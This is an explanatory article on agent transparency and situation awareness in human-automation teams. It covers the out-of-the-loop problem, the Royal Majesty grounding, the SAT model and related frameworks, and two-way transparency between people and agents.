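# Agent transparency and shared situation awareness in human-automation teams

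## Why people lose track of the automation they supervise

Agent transparency is how well an automated system's interface lets the person in charge understand the system's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design equipment, procedures and training around human abilities. Researchers have applied it to aircraft, drones, cars and nuclear plants, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

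Automation, broadly, is a machine doing a job that a person used to do. Researchers use "automation" and "agent" almost interchangeably, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). An agent is an automated system that pursues goals with some independence by sensing, deciding, and acting or recommending. The operator is the person who supervises the agent, directs it or works beside it.

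### From doing to supervising

A sailor steering by hand learns about the wind and current from how the ship responds to each turn of the wheel. An autopilot takes over the steering and leaves the sailor to set the course, watch the displays and step in if something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that supervising a machine is often harder than doing the work by hand. The operator needs more skill to understand the machine and take over from it, but no longer gets the daily practice that maintains skill. Automation reduces manual work for most of the day but often adds mental work at the most demanding moments.

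People who only watch automation lose awareness of what is going on and intervene more slowly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), human-factors researcher Mica Endsley attributes it to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, and the loss of mental engagement that comes with passive watching.

Displays matter because automation removes the feedback operators get from controlling a system by hand, so they see only what a designer chose to put on a screen. Endsley cites a 1999 review of aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, in which two of the biggest factors were pilots' inadequate understanding of the automation and the poor visibility of its behavior. A separate count found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

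People become less vigilant as they gain good experience with a reliable machine. Someone who has checked an instrument a thousand times and found it right every time has some grounds for checking it less. Aviation safety specialists call this complacency, though the word makes a habit learned from experience sound like a character flaw. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review from the American research organization MITRE, quotes an official definition: "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state."

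### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

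The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, estimating the ship's position from speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its track, and the error grew for more than 34 hours.

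The receiver signaled the switch with a series of chirps lasting one second in total. It then displayed "SOL" and "DR" (for "solution" and "dead reckoning") in very small characters on a three-inch-high screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The installer had left the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm unused. The receiver also sent the autopilot a signal marking the position data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for it. The map on the main console therefore went on showing the ship on course.

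Most of the crew's other safeguards depended on the same faulty data. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. Officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, had the right position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was cross-checking them deliberately. Somebody had also left the depth alarm at its harbor setting of zero. At the usual three meters, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

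By coincidence, a radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west. The chief officer did not confirm the target visually, because of the glare from the setting sun and because the map showed the ship on track. The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that the ship had passed it, having "checked the GPS." When lookouts reported high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

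All the officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, and the crew noticed the letters right after the grounding. The navigation system had worked well for them for three and a half years. The NTSB described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop" and judged that these officers were in effect "sailing the map display." It blamed the officers' excessive reliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

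People can lose track of automation even when they are busy. In 2013 the pilots of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco were working hard to correct a descent that had started too high. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change, and the aircraft hit a seawall, killing three passengers. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

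### Situation awareness

The officers on the Royal Majesty lacked situation awareness (SA), a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) adopts, divides SA into three levels.

Take a driver in the middle lane of a highway:

- **Level 1, perception.** The driver sees a van in the right lane closing on a slow truck, with its turn signal flashing.
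- **Level 2, comprehension.** The driver understands that the van is about to pull out, and that the gap in front of the driver's own car is the only space for it.
- **Level 3, projection.** The driver expects the van to be in the middle lane within a few seconds, dangerously close unless the car slows down now.

A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, needs the same three levels of SA about the automation. The driver needs to know whether it is switched on, whether it is tracking the van or only the car in front, and whether it will brake soon enough when the van moves over.

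The Royal Majesty's officers made errors at every level of situation awareness. They did not perceive the letters on the GPS screen. The chief officer perceived a buoy but misunderstood which one it was. All of them projected a routine run up the traffic lanes when the ship was heading for a shoal.

SA is easy to confuse with a mental model, which is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works. SA concerns the system's present state. A driver's mental model might include the fact that cruise control can be slow to respond to a vehicle cutting in, while SA includes knowing that a van is cutting in now. The two depend on each other, since people use their mental models to decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. The ship's officers understood the symbols on the GPS, but the NTSB thought they probably did not know that their position alarm could not detect this kind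 of failure. Without that knowledge, they could take the alarm's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Workload, the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity, does not by itself determine SA. The Royal Majesty's bridge crew had poor SA on a quiet night, and a busy driver can be fully aware.

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the automation. It is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Too much trust leads to misuse, where the operator relies on the automation when it is wrong, and too little leads to disuse, where the operator rejects it when it is right. People also look less often at things they trust, so a change in trust soon changes their situation awareness.

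Endsley has counted 47 studies, in fields including military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. However, some researchers dispute whether situation awareness is a sound scientific concept.

### What more automation does to awareness

One accident cannot show whether automation usually has these effects. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues examined that question in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

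Automation can be classified by which stage of a job the machine takes over and by its level, meaning how much of that stage the machine does. The stages are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, automation at these stages would alert staff to abnormal symptoms, offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an automatic pump. A system that offers a choice of options has a lower level of automation than one that acts unless a person vetoes it. Later stages and higher levels both count as a higher degree of automation.

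Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by results, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged it across the experiments.

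| Outcome | Experiments measuring it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| SA | 11 | −0.29 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked, and tended to make the job feel easier. But it also left people with poorer situation awareness and made them worse at taking over when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

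The finding on situation awareness (SA) is less certain. Five of the 11 experiments found that SA fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. The measure also mixed direct tests of SA with errors treated as signs of poor SA, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

The drawbacks increased most sharply between automation that analyzes information and automation that chooses the action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Only two of the six measured recovery from a breakdown, so the second figure is not decisive. The proposed explanation is still plausible: people understand a situation better when they have to decide what to do about it, and they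 lose that benefit once the machine decides for them.

The paper recommends keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure matters. It questions the older suggestion that a medium level of automation is the best compromise, because its results showed no level below which automation brought benefits without costs.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that adding automation to a system, and making that automation more reliable, lowers the chance that the people overseeing it will know what they need to know and be able to take control when they must. Adding automation can mean automating more functions, using it for longer periods, giving it higher levels of control or having it perform longer sequences of tasks. Engineers usually respond to a failure by making the system more reliable, which makes failures rarer but leaves the operator less prepared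 for those that remain. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, so a very reliable system may still be safer overall.

People are also poor judges of their own SA, so they often fail to look harder when they should. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% thought the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their SA, but 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on the system too much. Endsley thinks Autopilot may both help and harm SA. Drivers freed from steering have more time to look around, which can improve SA, but their attention also wanders, so their SA varies more than before.

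### Transparency as the proposed remedy

Automating less is one way out of the conundrum, but it gives up much of the benefit. Agent transparency is another. If operators lose track because the system shows them too little, it could show them more while still doing the work. Van de Merwe and colleagues use the phrase "free lunch" for the hope that transparency might ease the conundrum without reducing automation's benefits.

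Transparency gives people more to read, which could add to their workload. A 2015 U.S. Air Force report on autonomous systems noted that decision aids often slowed people's decisions without making them more accurate. Onnasch and colleagues looked for signs that better displays reduced the lumberjack effect and found none, though they had too few studies to rule it out.

The word "transparency" can mislead because researchers use it in two nearly opposite senses. "Seeing through" a system means that the user hardly notices it. For example, a surgeon or bomb-disposal technician working through a remote-controlled robot wants to feel in direct contact with the task, without delay or intrusive machinery. "Seeing into" a system, the sense used in "agent transparency," means that the interface shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. The map on the Royal Majesty came uncomfortably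 close to the first sense, because the ship's officers treated it as a direct view of the sea. The best-known framework for seeing into an agent, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, sorts what the interface should show into three levels that follow Endsley's.

Agent transparency differs from explainability in its timing. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) uses "display transparency" for information that helps the operator understand a system's actions as they happen, and "explainability" for information, usually given afterwards, about the logic behind a result. Display transparency contributes directly to situation awareness. Explanations mostly improve the operator's mental model, which helps situation awareness the next time, but they can also improve the decision at hand when there is time to study them before acting.

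On the Royal Majesty, a transparent display would have shown a plain notice on the main console that the position was now an estimate. An explanation after an earlier, harmless loss of signal could have taught the officers why their alarm had stayed silent, which they could not be expected to work out on watch with a shoal ahead.

The National Academies committee expects systems that learn to increase the need for both, because an operator's mental model goes out of date as the system changes. It also warns that explanations can increase trust even when they add no information, and can lead people to rely on a system more than they should. Drawing on a model of trust by John Lee and Katrina See, the committee notes that people come to trust a system partly because of how it makes them feel and whether it sounds like an expert, and partly because they understand its reasoning. An explanation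 in fluent professional language can therefore increase trust even if the system doesn't deserve it.

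## What an agent should show: the transparency frameworks

The SAT model is the most widely used list of what an agent should show its operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for soldiers who supervise robots and planning software, and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Earlier studies had found that operators sometimes doubted an agent's actions because they could not tell what state it was in or why it acted. The model sorts this missing information into three levels: what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed based their displays on SAT.

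The levels are easier to compare on one screen. Suppose an operator at a military base supervises a group of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, and a planning agent recommends which of them to send where. Guards report a man near the north fence, and fog is coming in. The agent offers two plans and recommends plan A:

- Plan A sends Hawk, a fast drone, and Panther, a ground vehicle.
- Plan B sends Heron, a slower drone that can stay in the air for hours, and Bison, a ground vehicle that is closer to the fence.

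The operator can accept plan A, switch to plan B, or modify either. The setting resembles IMPACT, a Defense Department project in which one person directs many vehicles with short commands, much as a coach calls plays. Hawk, Panther and some of the wording below come from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, one of five that Bhaskara (2017) reviewed in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The other details are illustrative.

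### Where the levels come from

Chen and colleagues drew mainly on three older ideas. The first is Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (SA), which describe what the operator needs to know. SAT lists what the agent's display has to show to support each level.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described the belief-desire-intention framework in 1995. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it has reason to pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. For example, the planner at the base believes that the man is at the north fence, has the goals of finding him and saving fuel, and has committed to plan A.

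This breakdown is useful when the operator dislikes plan A, because different mistakes by the agent need different corrections. The agent may be wrong about where the man is, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have picked a poor plan for the right goal.

The third idea comes from research on trust. Lee and See argued in 2004 that people's trust in automation rests on three things, the "three Ps":

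- Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and whether the operator is using it for that.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the task at hand.
- Performance is how well and how reliably it does the job, now and in the past.

Lee later proposed that interfaces should display all three, along with their history, in a simplified form that does not overwhelm the operator. The three Ps include the agent's track record, which beliefs, desires and intentions leave out. An operator who knows that the planner does well in clear weather and badly in fog will check plan A more carefully tonight.

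### One screen at three levels

Each level adds a few lines to the operator's screen.

| SAT level | What it covers | What the screen adds for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Goal: find the man at the north fence. Hawk flies to the fence, Panther follows on the base road. Both ready. |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | Arrival time counts most, fuel least. Hawk is the fastest drone. Bison is closer, but the service road is closed. |
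| 3 | Projected outcomes, the likelihood of success, and uncertainty | Hawk arrives in 4 minutes and can search for 30. Heron would take 9 minutes. Chance of finding the man: 70–85%. Search time uncertain; the plan assumes a short search. |

Level 1 information lets the operator check the plan against what they know. If a guard has just radioed that the man is now at the east gate, the goal on the screen is out of date. If Panther is in the workshop, its "ready" status is wrong. If the screen showed only "plan A recommended", the operator would have no reason to suspect either error. Designers can put much of this information on a map. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, each proposed route is a dashed line that turns solid when the operator confirms the plan.

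Level 2 lets the operator check the agent's reasons. The agent has ruled out Bison because of the closed road. If the operator knows that guards reopened the road an hour ago, the case for plan A is much weaker. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, describes a general version of this case. An agent plans around constraints x, y and z, and the operator, who has seen an intelligence report that the agent has not, tells it to ignore z. Unless the display shows that z influenced the plan, the operator may never realize that the plan needs correcting.

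Level 2 information can be shown graphically. In a design that Chen and colleagues borrow from Kilgore and Voshell, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. The same designers drew fuel as a grid of blocks, with a red line marking the level at which a vehicle must refuel. If the blocks for a proposed plan fall below the line, the operator can see that the plan uses too much fuel.

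Level 3 information helps the operator spot plans that look sensible now but are likely to go wrong later. Hawk can search for only 30 minutes. An operator who remembers that the last search in fog took an hour will see that Hawk may have to leave before anyone finds the man, and may prefer Heron even though it arrives five minutes later. The information at levels 1 and 2 doesn't reveal this problem. The line about search time follows the display in the Stowers experiment, which showed both what the agent was uncertain about and the assumption it had made to get around that uncertainty. The assumption is arguably more useful, because the operator can compare it with experience.

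Transparency is meant to calibrate people's trust in the agent, and Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. An operator who sees that plan A depends on a short search should trust it less tonight, but can accept it with more confidence on a clear day when the reasons are sound.

### Why an operator may need only levels 1 and 3

Endsley's levels build on one another, so the driver on the highway cannot foresee the van pulling out without first noticing its turn signal. The SAT levels, however, are separate kinds of information, and a display can include any combination of them. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator short of time, who may need to know only what the agent proposes (level 1) and the likely outcome (level 3).

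That shorter screen would show the operator at the base that Hawk and Panther are going to the north fence, when Hawk will arrive, and the chance of finding the man. It would take a few seconds to read and would still show that Hawk has only 30 minutes to search. It would not show that the agent is treating the service road as closed, so an operator who skips level 2 risks approving a plan based on an outdated constraint.

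The difference arises because Endsley's levels describe a person's understanding, while SAT describes the contents of a display. An experienced operator can often supply from memory the reasons a display leaves out. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*. They argue that people have strong mental models of familiar tasks and can infer an agent's intent from small cues, but that in unfamiliar tasks the agent has to spell out its reasoning or its forecasts.

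Experimenters have rarely tested the shortcut. All five experiments that Bhaskara reviewed added information in steps. The simplest display gave only basic information or a plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and further displays added projected outcomes, uncertainty or more detail about the reasoning, depending on the experiment. None compared a display of levels 1 and 3 with a full one, so they provide no evidence for the plausible claim that an operator in a hurry can do without the reasoning.

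### Four kinds of uncertainty

SAT places uncertainty at level 3, alongside the agent's projections. But an agent can be unsure about the present as well as the future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), following a model by Endsley and Jones, separates four kinds of uncertainty that matter to an operator:

- Data uncertainty comes from missing, old, conflicting or unreliable information. The sighting at the north fence is 20 minutes old, and a second guard reported a different position.
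- Comprehension uncertainty comes from the way the system combines and classifies its data. The agent has labeled the man an intruder, but the camera image could equally show a maintenance worker.
- Projection uncertainty concerns future events. The fog may thicken or lift within the hour.
- Decision uncertainty is the chance that the selected action will not have the desired result. Even if the agent is right about everything else, Hawk may miss the man.

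A single figure such as "70–85%" doesn't show which of these is the problem, and each needs a different response. The operator would message the guards if the data were old, look at the camera feed if the classification were doubtful, and check the weather if the forecast were uncertain. If the plan itself is the weak point, a second drone may help. A designer who adds uncertainty only at level 3 could leave the age of the sighting off the screen, even though every later estimate depends on it.

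Information about data quality can confuse people. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, an agent recommended a new route for a convoy because of dense fog. The most detailed version of the message added that the fog report was an hour old. The researchers did not intend this as a sign that the agent was unsure, but it seemed to create ambiguity for the operators. The fog could have remained or cleared since the report, and the message did not help them judge which was more likely.

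Numbers are generally a poor way to convey uncertainty, and Chen and colleagues collected evidence that people handle them badly. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest giving ranges or confidence limits, using graphics, and training operators to interpret extreme values. The evidence for this advice is mixed. In an air traffic control study by Bass and colleagues, a graphic showing the spread of possible speeds and headings worked better than a single probability, but adding the aircraft's projected path to the display did not make people significantly more accurate.

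For military settings, they advise describing outcomes as the chance of success, not the chance of failure. People take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses and prefer the safe option when it is described in terms of gains. Telling the operator there is "an 80% chance of finding him" therefore avoids the bias toward risk but introduces one toward safety.

### What the other frameworks would add

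In 2013, a year before SAT, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a broader model. According to Bhaskara, half of it covers what a robot should tell people about itself and the world, including its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyzes information, and what it detects around it. Much of this overlaps with SAT, but Lyons gives more attention to lasting facts about the system. For example, operators should know whether a robot can ever override a human order, and when and why it would.

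Lyons also wants operators to know where an agent's conclusions come from. If an operator knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, they can discount its findings when someone has tampered with the sensors. On the plan A screen, the extra line might be "Sighting from fence sensors; no camera image." If wind had been causing false alarms from the fence sensors all week, the operator would then want a second source before launching anything.

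The other half of Lyons's model, which has no counterpart in the original SAT levels, covers what the robot shows about its view of the human. The robot and the person need the same understanding of who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do alone. The robot should also sense when the person is tired or overloaded, show that it has noticed, and offer to take over some of the work or, if safety requires it, take control. At the base, the screen might add "You approve launches; the planner reroutes vehicles in flight" and "Six alerts in five minutes: hand the patrol drones to the planner?" The first line would help an operator who is waiting to be asked because they wrongly think each route change needs approval. The second depends on the agent judging the operator's workload correctly, and showing that judgment lets the operator correct it. The 2018 version of SAT also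 makes transparency two-way.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines doing a job together rely on each other. Some of these dependencies are unavoidable, as when Panther cannot leave until a guard opens the gate. Others are optional, as when a guard who happens to be near the fence could confirm the sighting. Designers work through the dependencies and ask what each party needs in order to manage them, under three headings:

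- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, by commands, advice or warnings.

Directability would change the plan A screen most, because the SAT levels only provide information. An operator who learns at level 2 that the agent is wrong about the road can reject plan A, but needs a control to correct the mistake. A coactive version of the screen would let the operator mark the road as open and have the agent plan again, or pair Heron with Panther and see how the arrival times change. Without such controls, the operator has to plan the mission by hand just when help would be most useful. Chen and colleagues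 recommend that interfaces let operators change an agent's assumptions and explore "what if" alternatives, but they did not build these controls into any of the three levels.

Endsley divides the situation awareness (SA) people need when working with AI into three kinds. Taskwork SA is awareness of the job itself: the man, the fence, the fog and the rest of the base. Agent SA is awareness of the AI system, including its condition, abilities and limits in the present situation. Teamwork SA is awareness of how the people and the AI are dividing the work and whether each can keep up. The National Academies committee lists what teamwork transparency should include: current goals, who is performing which function, each teammate's tasks and ability to perform them, and how one teammate's work affects the others.

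SAT is mostly about agent SA. An operator could read everything about plan A, understand the planner perfectly, and still miss a second man at the south gate. Under Endsley's division, the display would also include a live view of the fence and the wider base next to the recommendation, and a line showing which vehicles the planner is watching and which the operator is watching. The committee also credits Endsley and Christopher Wickens with the advice to show the raw data a system uses, so that people can notice its limits and biases. For example, a camera image of the man would let the operator check the label "intruder."

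All of these frameworks assume that the operator should be able to see into the agent. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses a system designed without that assumption, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS flight software, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing treated MCAS as a fail-safe background function and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Before two fatal crashes, faulty sensor readings activated it, and the pilots struggled against a system they could neither see nor understand. A level 1 message would at least have told them that MCAS was pushing the nose down.

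Silent automation can also be the right choice. Electronic stability control corrects skids in cars without informing the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues leave open whether there is a general way to tell which systems should be visible. One relevant difference is what the person has to do when the system fails. Boeing's design relied on pilots to trim the aircraft by hand, so they had to recognize the failure first.

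### The same information at different levels

Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared the SAT model, its 2018 extension, Lyons's model and coactive design. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson found that researchers testing these models had interpreted the SAT levels differently, which may explain some of the differences in results. They also judged the attempts to validate the models incomplete or inconclusive.

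The disagreement is easy to find in published displays:

| Information | Level in the 2014 model | Level elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals | 1 | 2 in Li and colleagues |
| The agent's planned actions | 1 | 3 in Li and colleagues |
| How much weight the agent gives each factor | 2 | 1 in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* |
| The strongest influence on the agent's reasoning | 2 | 1 in a robot experiment from the 2018 SAT paper |

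*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment on choosing between uncrewed vehicles, closely resembles the plan A example. Its low-transparency display, which the experiment's designers equated with level 1, showed how the decision aid weighted each vehicle's capabilities. Stowers and colleagues, however, showed participants the same kind of weighting as part of the agent's reasoning.

The ambiguity about which level information belongs to comes partly from the original paper. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. In their planning example, each vehicle's available fuel is level 1 information about its health, and then level 2 information about the resources behind the plan. Both placements are defensible, because the same number can describe a vehicle's condition or explain the agent's choice. The model therefore gives designers no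 clear rule for placing a fuel gauge.

Skraaning and colleagues found the same inconsistency among displays from the laboratory that created SAT, so different laboratories' readings of the paper do not fully explain it. They even found it within single designs, where content that supposedly belonged to one level appeared at another level or at more than one. They distinguish verification, which tests whether a display expresses the model, from validation, which tests whether the model correctly predicts how people will perform. Studies of SAT often confuse the two. If an experiment finds no benefit from level 3, the model may be wrong, or the display may not have contained the information the model assigns to level 3. Researchers cannot tell which until they have verified the display.

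Two of the experiments in Bhaskara's review are difficult to compare because their displays presented uncertainty differently. Mercado and colleagues found that people rated a display as more usable when it included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, while Stowers and colleagues found that adding uncertainty lowered the ratings. In the Mercado experiment, the uncertainty came directly after the reasoning, for instance as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. In the Stowers experiment, it came after a set of projected outcomes and included the agent's assumptions. Participants were therefore rating different additions to different screens, so the two results do not show that people like or dislike uncertainty information as such.

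Bhaskara dealt with this by dropping the SAT numbers and labelling the displays low, medium, high and very high in transparency, according to how much information each contained. However, "high" still covers predicted outcomes in one experiment and uncertainty in another. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, asked whether researchers were "comparing apples to bananas" and grouped experiments by whether one display disclosed one, two, or more than two types of information that the other did not. This makes it possible to combine studies that define the levels differently. But a fuel gauge and a full account of the agent's reasoning each count as one type, so an average across them can hide a useful addition among useless ones.

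## Shared situation awareness between people and agents

The original SAT levels cover what an operator needs to know about an agent. When the two divide a job between them, the agent also needs information about the operator, and they must agree on some facts. In 1995, Endsley defined team SA as the degree to which each team member has the awareness that their role requires. In 2001, Endsley and Jones defined shared SA as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the matters their roles have in common. Both definitions were written with teams of people in mind.

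### Two roles and the facts they share

Suppose a soldier and a small ground robot search a house together. The scenario comes from van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), who develop software for human-agent teams at the Dutch research organization TNO. The details are illustrative.

| Fact | Soldier needs it | Robot needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the other troops are | Yes | No |
| Whether a person in the house looks dangerous | Yes | No |
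| The robot's battery charge | No | Yes |
| Whether the robot can climb the stairs | No | Yes |
| Which rooms the team has searched | Yes | Yes |
| Who takes which room next | Yes | Yes |
| The way out | Yes | Yes |

Team SA covers the whole table, while shared SA covers only the last three rows. If the robot's battery gauge is wrong, team SA drops because the robot lacks a fact that its role requires. Shared SA is intact because the soldier and the robot still agree on everything they have in common. A fact must also reach every member who needs it. If the soldier hears that the stairs have collapsed but the robot's map still shows them as passable, the robot will drive to them.

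Now suppose the two differ on a fact they both need, whether the kitchen has been searched. The soldier steps into the kitchen, sees half of it, and leaves because of a noise upstairs. The robot's software marks a room as searched once anyone has entered it. The soldier expects the robot to finish the kitchen, since it always takes the nearest unsearched room. The robot drives past to the bedroom, finds nobody, and reports the ground floor clear. The soldier calls in the medics, who walk past a room where someone may be hiding, even though the soldier and the robot each acted sensibly on the information they had.

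Agreement alone would not have helped. If the soldier had glanced at the robot's map and assumed the kitchen had been searched, the two would have shared the same wrong picture. The Royal Majesty's alarm also stayed silent because two wrong positions agreed.

### Four supports for a common picture

The National Academies committee takes four supports for team situation awareness from Endsley and Jones's work on human teams. With any one of them, the team might have caught the mistake in the kitchen.

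- **Requirements** are what each member needs to know, including what each needs to know about the other's work. An analysis of the house search would show that "searched" is too coarse. The robot needs to know whether the soldier saw the whole room and intends to go back.
- **Devices** are the means of passing information, such as shared displays, radio and the surroundings themselves. The soldier could wear a small screen showing the robot's map, or chalk a mark on the kitchen door that the robot's camera can read.
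- **Mechanisms** are chiefly shared mental models, which let members interpret the same information in the same way. A soldier who knew that the robot counts entering a room as searching it would have known to correct the map.
- **Processes** are the team's working habits, such as announcing changes and checking each other's assumptions. "Kitchen half done" would have been enough, if the robot could act on it.

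Mechanisms are the weakest of the four factors in teams that form at short notice, because the members have not worked together long enough to learn one another's abilities and ways of thinking. These teams have to rely more on the other three.

The committee recommends fitting each display to one role and letting its user call up another role's view when needed, because showing more information is not always better. For example, a storm means flight delays to an air operations officer and stranded supply trucks to an army officer. Each may sometimes need to know how the storm affects the other, but neither wants both sets of details all the time.

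Van Diggelen and colleagues add a condition to the definition of shared SA, that the parties recognize which beliefs they share. Beliefs that meet this condition are called common ground, a term from the study of conversation. Common ground saves time because speakers can leave shared assumptions unstated, but wrongly assuming it exists causes errors. The soldier did not mention the kitchen because the state of the room seemed obvious.

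### What the agent has to represent

People have a lifetime of practice at guessing what a colleague knows, but designers have to build that ability into an agent. The committee lists three things that both people and agents need to model and keep up to date.

The first is the task, meaning its goals, who is doing what, the plans, the progress, and the current mode of any automation. In older systems the division of labor was mostly fixed, so operators could learn it once. When work passes back and forth between person and agent, the division of labor becomes part of the changing situation.

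The agent also needs a model of its teammate. If the robot recorded that the soldier spent four seconds in the kitchen and then ran upstairs, it could infer that the search was incomplete.

Finally, the system needs a model of itself that tracks its performance and limits. The committee calls this "self-awareness" without implying that the system is conscious. A robot whose camera cannot see behind a counter should mark the room as partly searched and ask for help.

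These models let an agent work out what to tell its teammate. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat this as a separate function, which includes withholding irrelevant facts to avoid overloading people. An agent should send relevant information whenever it can over an unreliable network, but it can wait until the person is less busy if the network is reliable. Mine-hunting teams with underwater vehicles can barely communicate during a mission, so they have to agree beforehand on how to handle surprises.

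Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that agents are less able than people to recognize, without being asked, that someone needs information. The National Academies committee leaves open whether an agent's model of its human teammate improves performance. Such a model can make the agent harder for the operator to predict, for example when the agent changes its behavior because it judges the operator to be tired.

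### Two-way transparency

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Jessie Chen and five coauthors extended SAT from one-way disclosure by the agent to two-way communication. The agent still discloses its goals, reasoning and projections, but the human now does the same, and each keeps the other informed about their part of any shared task. The person can change the plan, correct the reasoning, or supply information that alters the forecast.

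The extended model also connects the three levels. A new plan changes which constraints matter, and that changes the expected outcome. When the expected outcome does not occur, the agent revises its reasoning or its plan. So when the soldier corrects the robot by telling it that the kitchen is unfinished, the robot should update its map, make the kitchen its next destination, and push back its expected finishing time.

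In the model, the human and the agent disclose information to each other, but the human has more authority. The human has a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions and can intervene at any point, while the agent can only inform the human's decisions.

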